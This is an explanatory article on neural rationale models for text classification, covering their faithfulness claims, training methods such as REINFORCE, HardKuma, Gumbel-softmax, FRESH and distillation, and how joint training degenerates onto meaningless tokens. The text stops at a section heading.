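# Neural rationale models for text classification, and whether the rationale explains the prediction

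## What a rationale model is and what it is said to explain

Text classification means assigning a label to a text, such as spam or not spam for an email, positive or negative for a film review, or a number of stars for a product review. Neural networks do this well, but their output doesn't include an explanation of how they arrived at the label. A neural rationale model is an attempt to build that explanation into the system. One network picks some words from the text, another predicts the label from those words alone, and the user sees both the label and the words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, and most later work is a variation on it.

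### One beer review, two networks

Their opening example is a beer review of about sixty words. The reviewer had expected something else but found the beer delicious, then described its colour, finish and carbonation, and finally its aroma. The reviewer gave the beer five stars for look and four for smell. One task is to predict the rating for look.

The *selector* is a neural network that reads the whole review and computes, for each word, the probability of keeping it. From these probabilities the model draws a *mask*, a list with a one for every word it keeps and a zero for every word it drops. The kept words are the *rationale*. For this review, Lei and colleagues give the rationale as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". These are six of about sixty words, a *selection rate* of roughly 10%. The rest of the review, including the verdict that the beer was delicious, is the *complement*.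 The *classifier*, a separate network, receives the six words and predicts the star rating.

In symbols, let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_l)$ be the words of the text, $s$ the selector and $c$ the classifier. Then

$$m = s(x) \in \{0,1\}^l, \qquad \hat{y} = c(m \odot x) = c(s(x) \odot x),$$

where $m$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies each word's vector by its zero or one, and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. Notice that $x$ appears twice on the right-hand side. The classifier gets only what survives the mask, but the mask itself depends on every word of the text.

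Papers in this field also call the selector a generator or extractor, and the classifier a predictor.

In the original design, a rationale must be short, and it must be sufficient, meaning that the classifier should reach nearly the same prediction from the rationale as from the full text. The model is trained without labeled rationales, and training rewards accurate predictions from few and preferably adjacent words. Lei and colleagues assume that a short selection is interpretable to a person, and they optimize for sufficiency. Much of the later dispute goes back to that assumption.

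### Why build the explanation in

The older way to explain a classifier is *post hoc*, which means training the network first and then computing which words mattered to it. Some methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector, while others alter the text many times and track how the prediction changes. These methods work on networks that weren't designed to be explainable, but their record is poor. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which many such methods produced reasonable-looking explanations even for random networks. A reasonable-looking explanation from a method that does this is weak evidence about how a trained network works.

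Attention weights, the numbers many language networks use to combine information from different words, do not solve this problem, even though the network does compute with them. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) explains that a modern network's representation of the word "color" can already contain information from any other word in the review. A high weight on "color" in a heatmap is therefore a high weight on an unknown mixture of the text, stored at that word's position.

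In a rationale model, the mask removes words from the raw text before the classifier combines information from different words, so all of the classifier's later computation, however complicated, uses only the rationale. The appeal is that one can keep a powerful, opaque classifier and still say exactly which words it used as input.

The price in accuracy varies. Jain and colleagues trained a selector and a classifier separately, a scheme they call FRESH, and on film reviews their best version scored 0.94 with 30% of the words, against 0.95 for a network that read everything. On single sentences from film reviews, with 20% of the words, it was 0.81 against 0.90. (These scores are averages over the classes of the F1 measure explained below.)

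The preference for built-in explanations has lasted. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, still cite the unreliability of post-hoc methods as motivation for their work. But designers apply the label "inherently interpretable" to their own models, and attention was once given the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, want researchers to treat inherent interpretability as a claim like any other and test built-in explanations by the same standards as post-hoc ones.

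### Faithful, plausible, and how people mark words

The same paper distinguishes two properties of explanations. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people.

A rationale can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its prediction, and the reverse is also possible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of a bad prediction, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached any prediction. Plausible but unfaithful explanations can be harmful in court, where a judge who sees one for a reoffending score may rely on reasoning that never took place.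 Jacovi and Goldberg also think that no explanation that simplifies can be perfectly faithful, and would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

Plausibility is much the easier of the two to put a number on. Annotators mark the words that in their view justify the label, and a program compares the marks with the model's rationale. *Precision* is the share of the rationale's words that the annotators also marked. *Recall* is the share of the annotators' words that the rationale contains. *F1* combines them as

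$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is high only if both are. Say an annotator marks the entire 22-word sentence about the look of the beer. The six-word rationale lies wholly inside it, so precision is 100%, recall is 6/22 or 27%, and F1 is 43%. A low recall may just mean that the annotator marked generously.

In their evaluation, Lei and colleagues counted a selected word as correct if it came from a sentence about the right aspect of the beer. For appearance, their best selector kept 14% of the words with 96% precision, while an attention-based model with a similar selection rate reached 81%. A model can predict labels accurately even when its rationales agree poorly with human judgments. In a comparison on hotel service ratings in *FR* (2022), a paper on a modified rationale model, the original design predicted 97.5%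 of labels correctly, but its rationales reached an F1 of only 33.5%.

People do not fully agree on which words belong in a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts with human-marked rationales. For film reviews, they compared individual annotators with the majority mark for each word and got an average F1 of about 0.80. They note that a high F1 against human marks makes a rationale plausible but does not establish that the model relied on it.

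Four datasets come up again and again in this literature:

- *BeerAdvocate* has about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression, and for around 1,000 of them annotators recorded which aspect each sentence covers.
- *HotelReview* has hotel reviews with labels for location, service and cleanliness, and *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) shows human-marked rationales for all three.
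- *Stanford Sentiment Treebank* (SST) has single sentences from film reviews, 17 words long on average, with two or five classes of sentiment depending on the experiment.
- *ERASER Movies* has 2,000 positive or negative film reviews, averaging 774 words and punctuation marks, in which annotators marked the phrases that support the label.

### The claim and its three readings

The claim for rationale models is short: the classifier sees only the rationale, so the rationale is the explanation of the prediction.

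Papers across the field claim that a rationale explains the prediction because the classifier sees only the selected words. Jain and colleagues call their rationales faithful by construction. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes selection as a common way to ensure that models reveal how they use their input. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), restricting the classifier to the selected words ensures that they "were responsible for the classification". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the classifier's only input.

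The first half of the claim is a fact about the architecture. The second half depends on what one wanted explained, and there are at least three candidates:

1. *The classifier reading:* the rationale explains what the classifier did.
2. *The whole-model reading:* the rationale explains why the selector and classifier together gave this text this prediction.
3. *The data reading:* the rationale explains why the text has its label in the data, for example why the reviewer gave five stars.

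The architecture secures a limited form of the classifier reading. If the mask is held fixed, changing words outside the rationale cannot change the prediction. The rationale therefore shows which words the classifier had available, but not which of the six words about the colour counted most or how the network combined them, as Jain and colleagues concede. They limit their guarantee to faithfulness with respect to the classifier, and list among the limitations that their method cannot readily explain why the selector chose a particular rationale.

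An unselected word can still affect a rationale model's prediction, because the selector reads the whole text and may produce a different mask if that word changes. Liu and colleagues credit rationale models with a "certification of exclusion", meaning a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds for the classifier when the mask is fixed, but the architecture does not ensure it for the whole model.

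Researchers in the field may not all be trying to explain the same thing. Lei and colleagues wanted doctors and others to be able to check the basis of a model's decisions, which seems to mean explaining the whole model. Liu and colleagues describe the design as "data-centric", meant to explain the connection between a text and its label rather than the output of a specific model. There is a similar ambiguity in post-hoc methods that divide credit for a prediction among the input's features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice for those methods depends on the application.

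The same goes for rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg list some of their uses. A developer debugging a model wants to know whether it picked the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, and the classifier reading helps a lot with the second possibility. Someone disputing a decision in a legal setting may say that the model wrongly ignored some part of the text, or suspect that it used a part it should have ignored, and so needs the whole-model reading. A brewer who wants to learn from a million reviews what makes a beer look good has no interest in the model itself and needs the data reading.

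### The beer review again

The readings can easily disagree on the beer review. Suppose the selector has learned to respond to the word "delicious" in the first sentence. When that word is present, the selector keeps the phrase about the pleasant colour. If the word is changed to "undrinkable", the selector instead keeps "a limited amount of carbonation", from which the classifier predicts two stars. The reviewer's description of the beer's look is the same in both versions.

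For the original review, this model shows the colour phrase as its rationale and predicts five stars. The classifier reading holds because the classifier received only the colour phrase. The data reading probably holds too, since a pleasant colour is a good reason to give five stars for look, and an annotator would accept the selection. The whole-model reading fails because the word that tipped the prediction, "delicious", is not in the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the general pattern, in which a selector in effect determines the label from one stretch of text and passes on another that will lead the classifier to the same answer.

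Suppose instead that the selector keeps "i thought it was delicious", that it would keep those words whatever the rest of the review contained, and that the classifier uses them to predict five stars for look. The rationale is then a fair account of the classifier and of the whole model, but a poor account of the label, because the reviewer was rating the look. The prediction will still often be right, because ratings for different aspects of a beer tend to rise and fall together. Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5% between these ratings across the beer reviews, high enough that they trained on subsets of reviews chosen to weaken it.

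Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, give the example of a review with a positive score for smell. The sentence about smell, the one about palate and the overall verdict all predict the score well, but only the sentence about smell is the reason for it. They also present a toy model in which one feature causes the label, another results from the label, and a third has no direct link to the label but depends on the other two features. With the probabilities they choose, each feature alone predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, so training a selector only for accuracy does not favour the cause. Chang and colleagues accept that such rationales may still be faithful to the model's behaviour, but object that they do not explain the relationship between text and label.

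The data reading can fail more crudely than that. Liu and colleagues show a beer review labelled positive for appearance, which a trained rationale model also classified as positive. The review opens by describing a murky, honey-coloured beer with a low head, but the rationale is just a full stop. They call the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The full stop is still a faithful explanation under the narrow definition, because the classifier received it and predicted the right label.

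## How the selector and the classifier are trained

The training data for a rationale model contains texts and labels but no masks, so nothing in it marks "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as a good choice of words. The selector can learn only from how well the classifier does with the selected words, and the classifier can learn only from the words that the selector passes on. Dai and Goebel (2026) call this a "chicken and egg" problem in *Learn from A Rationalist*. Training is harder still because a mask is a list of yes-or-no choices, which the usual way of training neural networks cannot handle directly.

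### The joint objective

Lei and colleagues rescale the star ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and assign a cost to each mask. For a text $x$ with rating $y$,

$$\text{cost}(m) = \big(c(m \odot x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the classifier's prediction from the rationale. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda_1$ for every word kept. The third adds $\lambda_2$ for every break, a point where the mask switches between keeping and dropping, so a phrase gets a smaller penalty than the same number of scattered words. Without the penalty per word, the selector could keep the whole text, and the model would then be an ordinary classifier, as Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*.

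During training the mask is random. The selector computes a probability for each word, and a random draw then settles whether the word stays. Write $p(m \mid x)$ for the probability of drawing mask $m$. Training adjusts the selector's parameters $\theta_s$ and the classifier's parameters $\theta_c$ together to minimise the average cost over these draws, summed over all the training texts:

$$\min_{\theta_s, \theta_c} \sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m \mid x)}\big[\text{cost}(m)\big].$$

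Lei and colleagues tried two selectors. The simpler one samples whether to select each word, independently of the other words' samples given the text. In the other, each choice also depends on earlier choices, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

The beer review experiments use values of $\lambda_1$ between 0.0002 and 0.0004, with $\lambda_2$ set to twice $\lambda_1$. An average review has 145 words, so a rationale of 14% is about 20 words and adds a penalty of about 0.006 when $\lambda_1$ is 0.0003. A comparable network that reads the full text has a mean squared error of about 0.009. Because the penalty and the error are of similar size, a modest change in $\lambda_1$ can shift the balance between them. $\lambda_1$ sets the penalty for each selected word, not the number of words selected, so getting a particular selection rate requires training with several values of $\lambda_1$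 and checking how many words each model selects.

The training objective depends only on the accuracy of the prediction, the length of the rationale and the number of breaks in it. A short phrase that predicts the rating well therefore has a low loss, whether or not it is the reason for the rating.

### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks the gradient

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent. A program works backwards from the output through every step of the calculation to compute how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. This works only if tiny changes in the parameters affect the output.

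Suppose the selector gives the word "wonderful" a probability of 0.62. To draw the mask, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the word if the number is below 0.62. If the number is 0.30, the word stays, and it would also stay at a probability of 0.61 or 0.63. A tiny change in the probability changes neither the mask nor the prediction, so the derivative is zero. The mask changes only when the probability crosses 0.30, where it jumps. Either way, the error gives no usable information about whether the selector should have given the word a higher or lower probability.

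In principle, one could avoid drawing masks by adding up the loss for every possible mask, weighted by its probability. That sum changes smoothly with the selector's parameters, but it is practical to compute only for short texts. A five-word text has 32 possible masks, while a 145-word review has more than $10^{43}$.

### The sampled gradient

Lei and colleagues rewrite the gradient of this enormous sum as an average, and then estimate the average from a few draws. For a given mask, only $p(m \mid x)$ depends on the selector's parameters, so

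$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_s} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(m)\big] = \sum_m \text{cost}(m)\, \frac{\partial p(m \mid x)}{\partial \theta_s}.$$

The derivative of a logarithm is $\partial \log p = \partial p / p$, which means $\partial p = p \cdot \partial \log p$. Substituting this gives

$$\sum_m p(m \mid x)\, \text{cost}(m)\, \frac{\partial \log p(m \mid x)}{\partial \theta_s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(m)\, \frac{\partial \log p(m \mid x)}{\partial \theta_s}\right].$$

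The right-hand side is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so the program can estimate it by drawing a few masks, computing the bracket for each, and taking the mean. The loss enters only as a number, so the program does not need to differentiate through the yes-or-no choice. This estimator is called the score function estimator, or REINFORCE, after a 1992 article by Ronald Williams.

The classifier is easier to train than the selector. Once the program has drawn a mask, the classifier predicts a rating from the selected words, so ordinary gradient descent can train it.

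### A worked example

Suppose the text is "pours flat but smells wonderful", with a smell rating of 0.9. The penalties are 0.02 per word and 0.01 per break, counting breaks only between neighbouring words. These penalties are much larger than those for real reviews because the text is so short. The selector is untrained and keeps each word with probability 0.5.

The program draws two masks. The first, 00011, keeps "smells wonderful", and the classifier predicts 0.85. The squared error is 0.0025, the penalty for keeping two words is 0.04, and the single break between "but" and "smells" adds 0.01, for a total of 0.0525. The second mask, 11000, keeps "pours flat", and the classifier predicts 0.3. The squared error is 0.36, the penalties are the same, and the total is 0.41.

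For each word, let the selector output a score $a_t$, which it turns into the probability $p_t = 1/(1 + e^{-a_t})$. With independent draws, the derivative of $\log p(m \mid x)$ with respect to $a_t$ works out to $m_t - p_t$. That is $+0.5$ for a word the mask kept and $-0.5$ for a word it dropped. Multiplying by the cost gives each mask's contribution to the gradient:

| Word | Mask 00011, cost 0.0525 | Mask 11000, cost 0.41 | Average | Average with baseline |
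|---|---|---|---|---|
| pours | −0.026 | +0.205 | +0.089 | +0.089 |
| flat | −0.026 | +0.205 | +0.089 | +0.089 |
| but | −0.026 | −0.205 | −0.116 | 0 |
| smells | +0.026 | −0.205 | −0.089 | −0.089 |
| wonderful | +0.026 | −0.205 | −0.089 | −0.089 |

Gradient descent moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the selector becomes less likely to pick "pours" and "flat" and more likely to pick "smells" and "wonderful", as it should. However, the score for "but" changes the most, even though neither mask contained that word. With a step size of 1, its probability of being selected rises from 0.5 to 0.529, while that of "wonderful" rises only to 0.522.

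Because every cost is positive, the estimator makes each drawn mask less likely in proportion to its cost, even the good one. Both masks left out "but", so making them less likely makes "but" more likely. The estimate is still right on average. Over thousands of draws, "but" would be in half of the masks and this spurious effect would cancel out, although it doesn't with only two draws.

The standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the cost, so that a mask becomes less likely only if its cost is higher than usual. Here the baseline is the mean cost, 0.23125. The first mask's cost is 0.17875 below the mean, and the second's is 0.17875 above it. The two contributions for "but" are now $+0.089$ and $-0.089$, which cancel. The averages for the other four words do not change, because each was in exactly one of the two masks.

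Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from the cost doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all masks add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so $\mathbb{E}[b \cdot \partial \log p] = b \cdot \partial 1 = 0$. A mean that includes the mask's own cost isn't quite a constant. With two draws, using it as the baseline halves the gradient estimate on average but doesn't change its direction. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, describe a method that avoids this by comparing each draw only with the mean of the others. They also note that the variance of the sampled gradient grows in proportion to the number of choices, which is a problem for long texts. The derivation by Lei and colleagues has no baseline, and they mention variance reduction only as a possible improvement.

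### The results of 2016

Even so, the method worked well on beer reviews. For appearance, the best selector reached 96.3% precision while selecting 14% of the words. The attention-based model reached 80.6% while selecting 13%, and a much simpler model, which picked the single words and word pairs with the highest weights, reached 38.3%. With 7% of the words selected, the rationale model's precision was 95.1% for smell, against 88.4% for attention, and 80.2% for palate, against 65.3%. The selector that drew each word independently was only slightly behind the best one, with 94.8% precision for appearance.

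Precision was low in the first passes over the data and rose after a few more, roughly as expected when an untrained selector sends random words to an untrained classifier.

Bastings and colleagues later reimplemented the model and got similar figures on this data: 94.8% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.5% for palate. These figures measure plausibility at the level of sentences, but they don't show why the selector chose those words.

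Training was less dependable when Jain and colleagues rebuilt the model on BERT, a large pretrained language network. They searched over 20 settings of the penalties, then repeated the training with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. On the single sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, one version scored from 0.47 to 0.84, depending only on the seed. With many of the settings, the selector also missed the intended length altogether, keeping either the whole text or nothing.

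### HardKuma: masks that can be partly on

Bastings and colleagues replaced the coin flip with a random number that is sometimes exactly 0, sometimes exactly 1, and sometimes in between. It comes from a distribution they call HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution on which they built it. For each word, the draw goes as follows:

1. The selector computes two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, which set the shape of the distribution.
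2. The program draws $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes $k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}$. This $k$ follows a Kumaraswamy distribution and lies strictly between 0 and 1.
3. It stretches $k$ to a slightly wider range, for example from $-0.1$ to $1.1$, by computing $t = -0.1 + 1.2k$.
4. It cuts off whatever sticks out: $h = \min(1, \max(0, t))$. Everything below 0 becomes exactly 0, and everything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

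With $a = b = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $k = 0.036$ and $t = -0.057$, so $h = 0$ and the word is dropped. A draw of $u = 0.9$ gives $t = 1.076$, so $h = 1$ and the word is kept fully. A draw of $u = 0.5$ gives $h = 0.575$, and the classifier receives the word's vector multiplied by 0.575. With these values of $a$ and $b$, about 16% of draws drop the word, 21% keep it fully, and the remaining 63% scale its vector down. The selector can learn other values of $a$ and $b$ that put most of the probability on $h = 0$ and $h = 1$.

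The draw of $u$ doesn't depend on the selector, and for a given $u$ the result changes smoothly with $a$ and $b$ as long as it lies strictly between 0 and 1. On those draws, ordinary backpropagation can carry the gradient of the prediction error back to the selector. On draws that end at exactly 0 or 1, a tiny change in $a$ or $b$ has no effect, so the selector learns from the classifier only through the draws that fall in between.

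The penalties no longer need sampling either, because the probability of dropping a word has an exact formula. The program can use it to compute and differentiate the expected number of kept words and the expected number of breaks. In the example above, the word adds $1 - 0.16 = 0.84$ to the expected number of kept words.

This also lets Bastings and colleagues set a target selection rate. The penalty for selecting words adjusts during training, rising while the selector keeps too many words and falling while it keeps too few. On beer reviews, they got exactly their target rates. When they tried the same method with the coin-flip model, training became unstable, and in some runs the selector kept every word.

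HardKuma raised precision to 98.1% for appearance using 13% of the words, 96.8% for smell using 7%, and 89.8% for palate using 7%. On the five-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it classified 45.8% of sentences correctly using about 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for the coin-flip model and 47.4% for a network given every word. Annotators had marked a large share of the dropped words as neutral.

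After training, the model stops drawing at random and uses the most likely of the three cases for each word. If that is the in-between case, it uses a fraction. Words at zero still contribute nothing, but a plain list of the selected words doesn't show when one of them reached the classifier at, for example, 30% strength. The precision figures also count such a word as selected.

### Gumbel-softmax: soft choices that harden during training

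Dai and Goebel describe another continuous replacement, Gumbel-softmax, as a standard component of later rationale models. Jang and colleagues developed it for choices among any number of categories, but a rationale model needs only two, *keep* and *drop*.

It starts from an exact way to make a random choice. Take the logarithm of each option's probability, add a random number $g = -\log(-\log u)$ with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, and choose the option with the larger sum. The numbers $g$ follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and with them this procedure picks each option exactly as often as its probability demands. As in HardKuma, the randomness is now separate from the selector, but "choose the larger" is still a jump. So Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax, which gives each option a share:

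$$S_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the option's probability, and $\tau$, the *temperature*, controls how sharp the choice is. Suppose the selector gives "wonderful" a 0.6 probability of being kept, and the random numbers are 0.2 for *keep* and 0.9 for *drop*. Adding each random number to the log of its option's probability gives $-0.31$ for *keep* and $-0.02$ for *drop*, so an exact draw would drop the word. The soft version keeps 49% of it at a temperature of 5, 43% at 1, and 5% at 0.1.

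At high temperatures, the gradients are steady but the selector's choices are far from a true yes or no. Lowering the temperature brings the choices closer to yes or no but makes the gradients erratic, so the temperature usually starts high and is lowered as training goes on.

A soft mask is a problem for a rationale model because it lets a little of every word through to the classifier at any temperature above zero. The *straight-through* variant avoids this by rounding the shares to 0 or 1 in the forward pass, so the classifier receives only whole words. The backward pass uses the gradient of the soft version, as if there had been no rounding. This gradient is biased because it belongs to a slightly different calculation from the one the model performed. Bastings and colleagues chose to stay with unbiased estimators.

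The original evidence for Gumbel-softmax comes from images of handwritten digits. In one task, a network with yes-or-no units had to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half. The loss (lower is better) was 72.0 with the sampled gradient, 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 with its straight-through variant. These results show how well such networks train, but not whether their choices explain anything.

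### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues gave up joint training altogether. Their procedure, FRESH, uses three models in a row.

Training starts with a *support model*, an ordinary BERT classifier that reads the full text and predicts the label. This model is used only to score each word's importance, based on either the attention weights in its second-to-last layer or the sensitivity of its output to each word's vector. A simple rule then turns the scores into a mask that keeps either the $k$ words with the highest scores or the unbroken stretch of $k$ words with the highest total score. Finally, a new classifier is trained on the selected words and the labels.

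The selector here is the support model together with the rule. One can also train a separate network to reproduce the masks. This alone did not improve the results, but training the network on human-marked rationales at the same time helped a little on one of the two datasets where Jain and colleagues tried it.

When the selector is fully trained before the classifier, no gradient has to pass through the mask that marks the selected words. Training doesn't require sampling masks or tuning a penalty on each selected word. This order also removes the feedback between the two networks that leads to degeneration, but the choice of words may still encode the label.

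The table compares FRESH with the coin-flip model and HardKuma, both rebuilt on BERT. For the better version of each method, it gives F1 scores averaged over the classes, with the lowest and highest scores from the five seeds in brackets. AG News contains news articles to sort by topic, Evidence Inference contains abstracts of medical trials, and MultiRC contains passages with a question and an answer to judge as true or false.

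| Dataset (selection rate) | Full text | Coin flips | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.77 (0.18–0.78) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| ERASER Movies (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | – | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
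| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

FRESH scores higher on every dataset except AG News, and its scores mostly vary less across random seeds. The table is weaker evidence against HardKuma than against the coin-flip model, because Jain and colleagues searched for good settings for the coin-flip model but ran HardKuma with its original ones. They also trained only the top two layers of BERT, and they suspect that replacing word vectors with zeros, as HardKuma does, disrupts the network when its lower layers can't adapt. Both joint models also tended to keep all of the text or none of it, so Jain and colleagues forced the rationales to the required length at test time.

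The paper's title describes its rationales as faithful "by construction" in a narrow sense. The final classifier receives only the selected words, so one can present them as what it used. This argument doesn't depend on the importance scores. Jain and colleagues state that the scores need not explain the support model's predictions, so they can use attention weights even though they consider those weights misleading as explanations in their own right. By the same argument, a selector that kept words at random would also produce rationales that are faithful by construction.

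Separate training makes optimisation easier. The guarantee still covers only the classifier, because the support model may have relied on words that the rule then left out.

### Self-training on the full text

All the methods so far restrict what the classifier reads, and most lose some accuracy as a result. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (EMNLP 2024), a single network instead reads the full text and outputs a prediction and, for each class, a mask with values between 0 and 1.

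The network learns to classify in the ordinary way. To train the mask for the correct class, the program makes two altered copies of the text:

$$x^{+} = m \cdot x + (1 - m) \cdot b, \qquad x^{-} = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot b,$$

where $b$ is an uninformative filler vector. The first copy fades out everything the mask leaves out, and the second fades out everything it includes. Both go back through the same network. Training then adjusts the mask so that the network still predicts the right label from the first copy but gives that label a low probability on the second. It does not teach the network to classify the altered copies better. Since the mask fades words instead of dropping them, there is no random draw and the gradient is exact.

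The method also replaces the penalty on breaks, because strengthening it quickly led to masks with all of the words or none. Each word now spreads its weight to its neighbours, which yields longer stretches of text. Training steers the spread toward a width at which the next word receives 72% of the weight and the one after it 26%.

On film reviews, the network reached a classification F1 of 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier and 0.930 for a rebuilt version of the original two-network design. The paper attributes the small gain over the ordinary classifier to chance variation between runs. When each model kept as many words as the annotators did, the network's agreement with the human-marked words was 0.544, compared with 0.508 for the two-network design. On scientific abstracts about invasive species, sorted into ten classes, the agreement was 0.416, compared with 0.270.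 The paper describes this agreement as achieved without explicit supervision, but human marks helped decide which stage of training to keep.

Comprehensiveness, which measures how far the predicted probability falls when the rationale is removed, was 0.851 on film reviews, compared with 0.210 for the two-network design. But a high score is unsurprising, because training on the second altered copy optimizes for almost the same thing, a low probability without the rationale.

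Because the classifier in this design reads every word, the architecture no longer guarantees that it uses only the selected words, and a change outside the mask can alter the prediction directly. This is no longer a rationale model in the sense used here, and the only evidence that its rationales are faithful comes from measurements like comprehensiveness.

### Learning rationales from a larger model

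Dai and Goebel keep the guarantee and address the chicken-and-egg problem with a method called REKD. It first trains a rationale model built on a large network, the teacher, using straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The penalty is the squared difference between the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) kept and a target number. For a 256-token film review, a 10% target is about 26 tokens. A rationale model built on a smaller network, the student, then trains on the same texts with the teacher's help.

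The student's objective is a weighted sum of two terms. The first, with weight 0.3, combines the student's prediction error and rationale length. The second, with weight 0.7, trains the student to match the teacher's shares of *keep* and *drop* for each token and its predicted class probabilities. Both models use the same temperature, which falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the student first matches shares that only slightly favor *keep* or *drop* and later matches nearly definite selections.

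On IMDB film reviews, with about 10% of the tokens selected and results averaged over ten runs, the accuracies were:

| Network | Full text | Rationale model alone | Rationale model with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (the teacher) | 0.914 | 0.912 | – |
| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

Both student models did better when given a tenth of the text and a teacher than when given the full text and no teacher. The comparison somewhat favors the rationales, because only the students given them had a teacher. The experiments also don't separate the benefit of copying the teacher's selections from the benefit of copying its predictions, which is already known to help small networks. In a further experiment on images, students that only copied the teacher did worse than those also trained on their own objective.

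Dai and Goebel measure success by accuracy at a fixed selection rate and argue against scoring rationales by agreement with people. They reason that if a model has learned from biased data to diagnose cancer from the name of the hospital, that name is a good rationale because it truthfully reflects the model and warns the user. This argument depends on the selector showing the words that led to the diagnosis, and accuracy alone can't establish that it does. In REKD, a word might also be in the rationale because the teacher's selector kept it.

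## How joint training settles on meaningless words, and the remedies

A rationale model can classify a beer review correctly from a single punctuation mark. One example is the full stop that Liu and colleagues found. *FR* reports another, in which the original two-network design kept only a hyphen from a review that complains of "stale cereal grains" in the smell, and correctly predicted a negative rating. The hyphen has nothing to do with the smell of beer, but it came to predict the label because the selector and the classifier adapt to each other during training.

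### How a full stop comes to signal a positive review

Suppose a training set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every review contains a full stop, so the presence of a full stop in the data doesn't help predict the label. An untrained selector keeps words more or less at random, and by chance it keeps a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones.

The classifier reads only the rationales. Of the 100 rationales with a full stop, 60 come from positive reviews, so the classifier learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.6 when it reads a full stop and 0.4 when it doesn't. The usual loss for classification is *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. For a positive review, the loss is 0.51 with the full stop and 0.92 without it. For a negative review, the two losses are swapped. Training therefore pushes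 the selector to keep full stops in positive reviews and drop them in negative ones. The selector can do this because it reads the whole text, where words like "delicious" show which reviews are positive.

Suppose the counts are 80 and 20 after some training. The classifier now gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 when it reads a full stop, so the loss for a positive review is 0.22 with the full stop and 1.61 without it. This gap has grown from 0.41 to 1.39, so training pushes the selector harder. At 100 and 0, every prediction is right and the loss is zero. The length penalty doesn't prevent this, because a lone full stop incurs a smaller penalty than a phrase about the beer's colour.

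The same loop often amplifies a good phrase too. But the classifier tends to learn faster than the selector, so it can fit a poor selection before the selector has found a better one. *FR* varied the training step size for each network and found that the rationales usually agreed better with human marks when the classifier took smaller steps than the selector. The best result came when the classifier's steps were about a fifth as large as the selector's.

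The type of label also matters. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* argues that ratings on a scale give the selector more detailed feedback than positive or negative labels. With 10% of the words selected, its rebuilt version of the 2016 model reached 90.1% precision on ratings and 86.1% on two classes. This may partly explain why the 2016 results on beer reviews, which used ratings, looked so good.

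### Degeneration and interlocking

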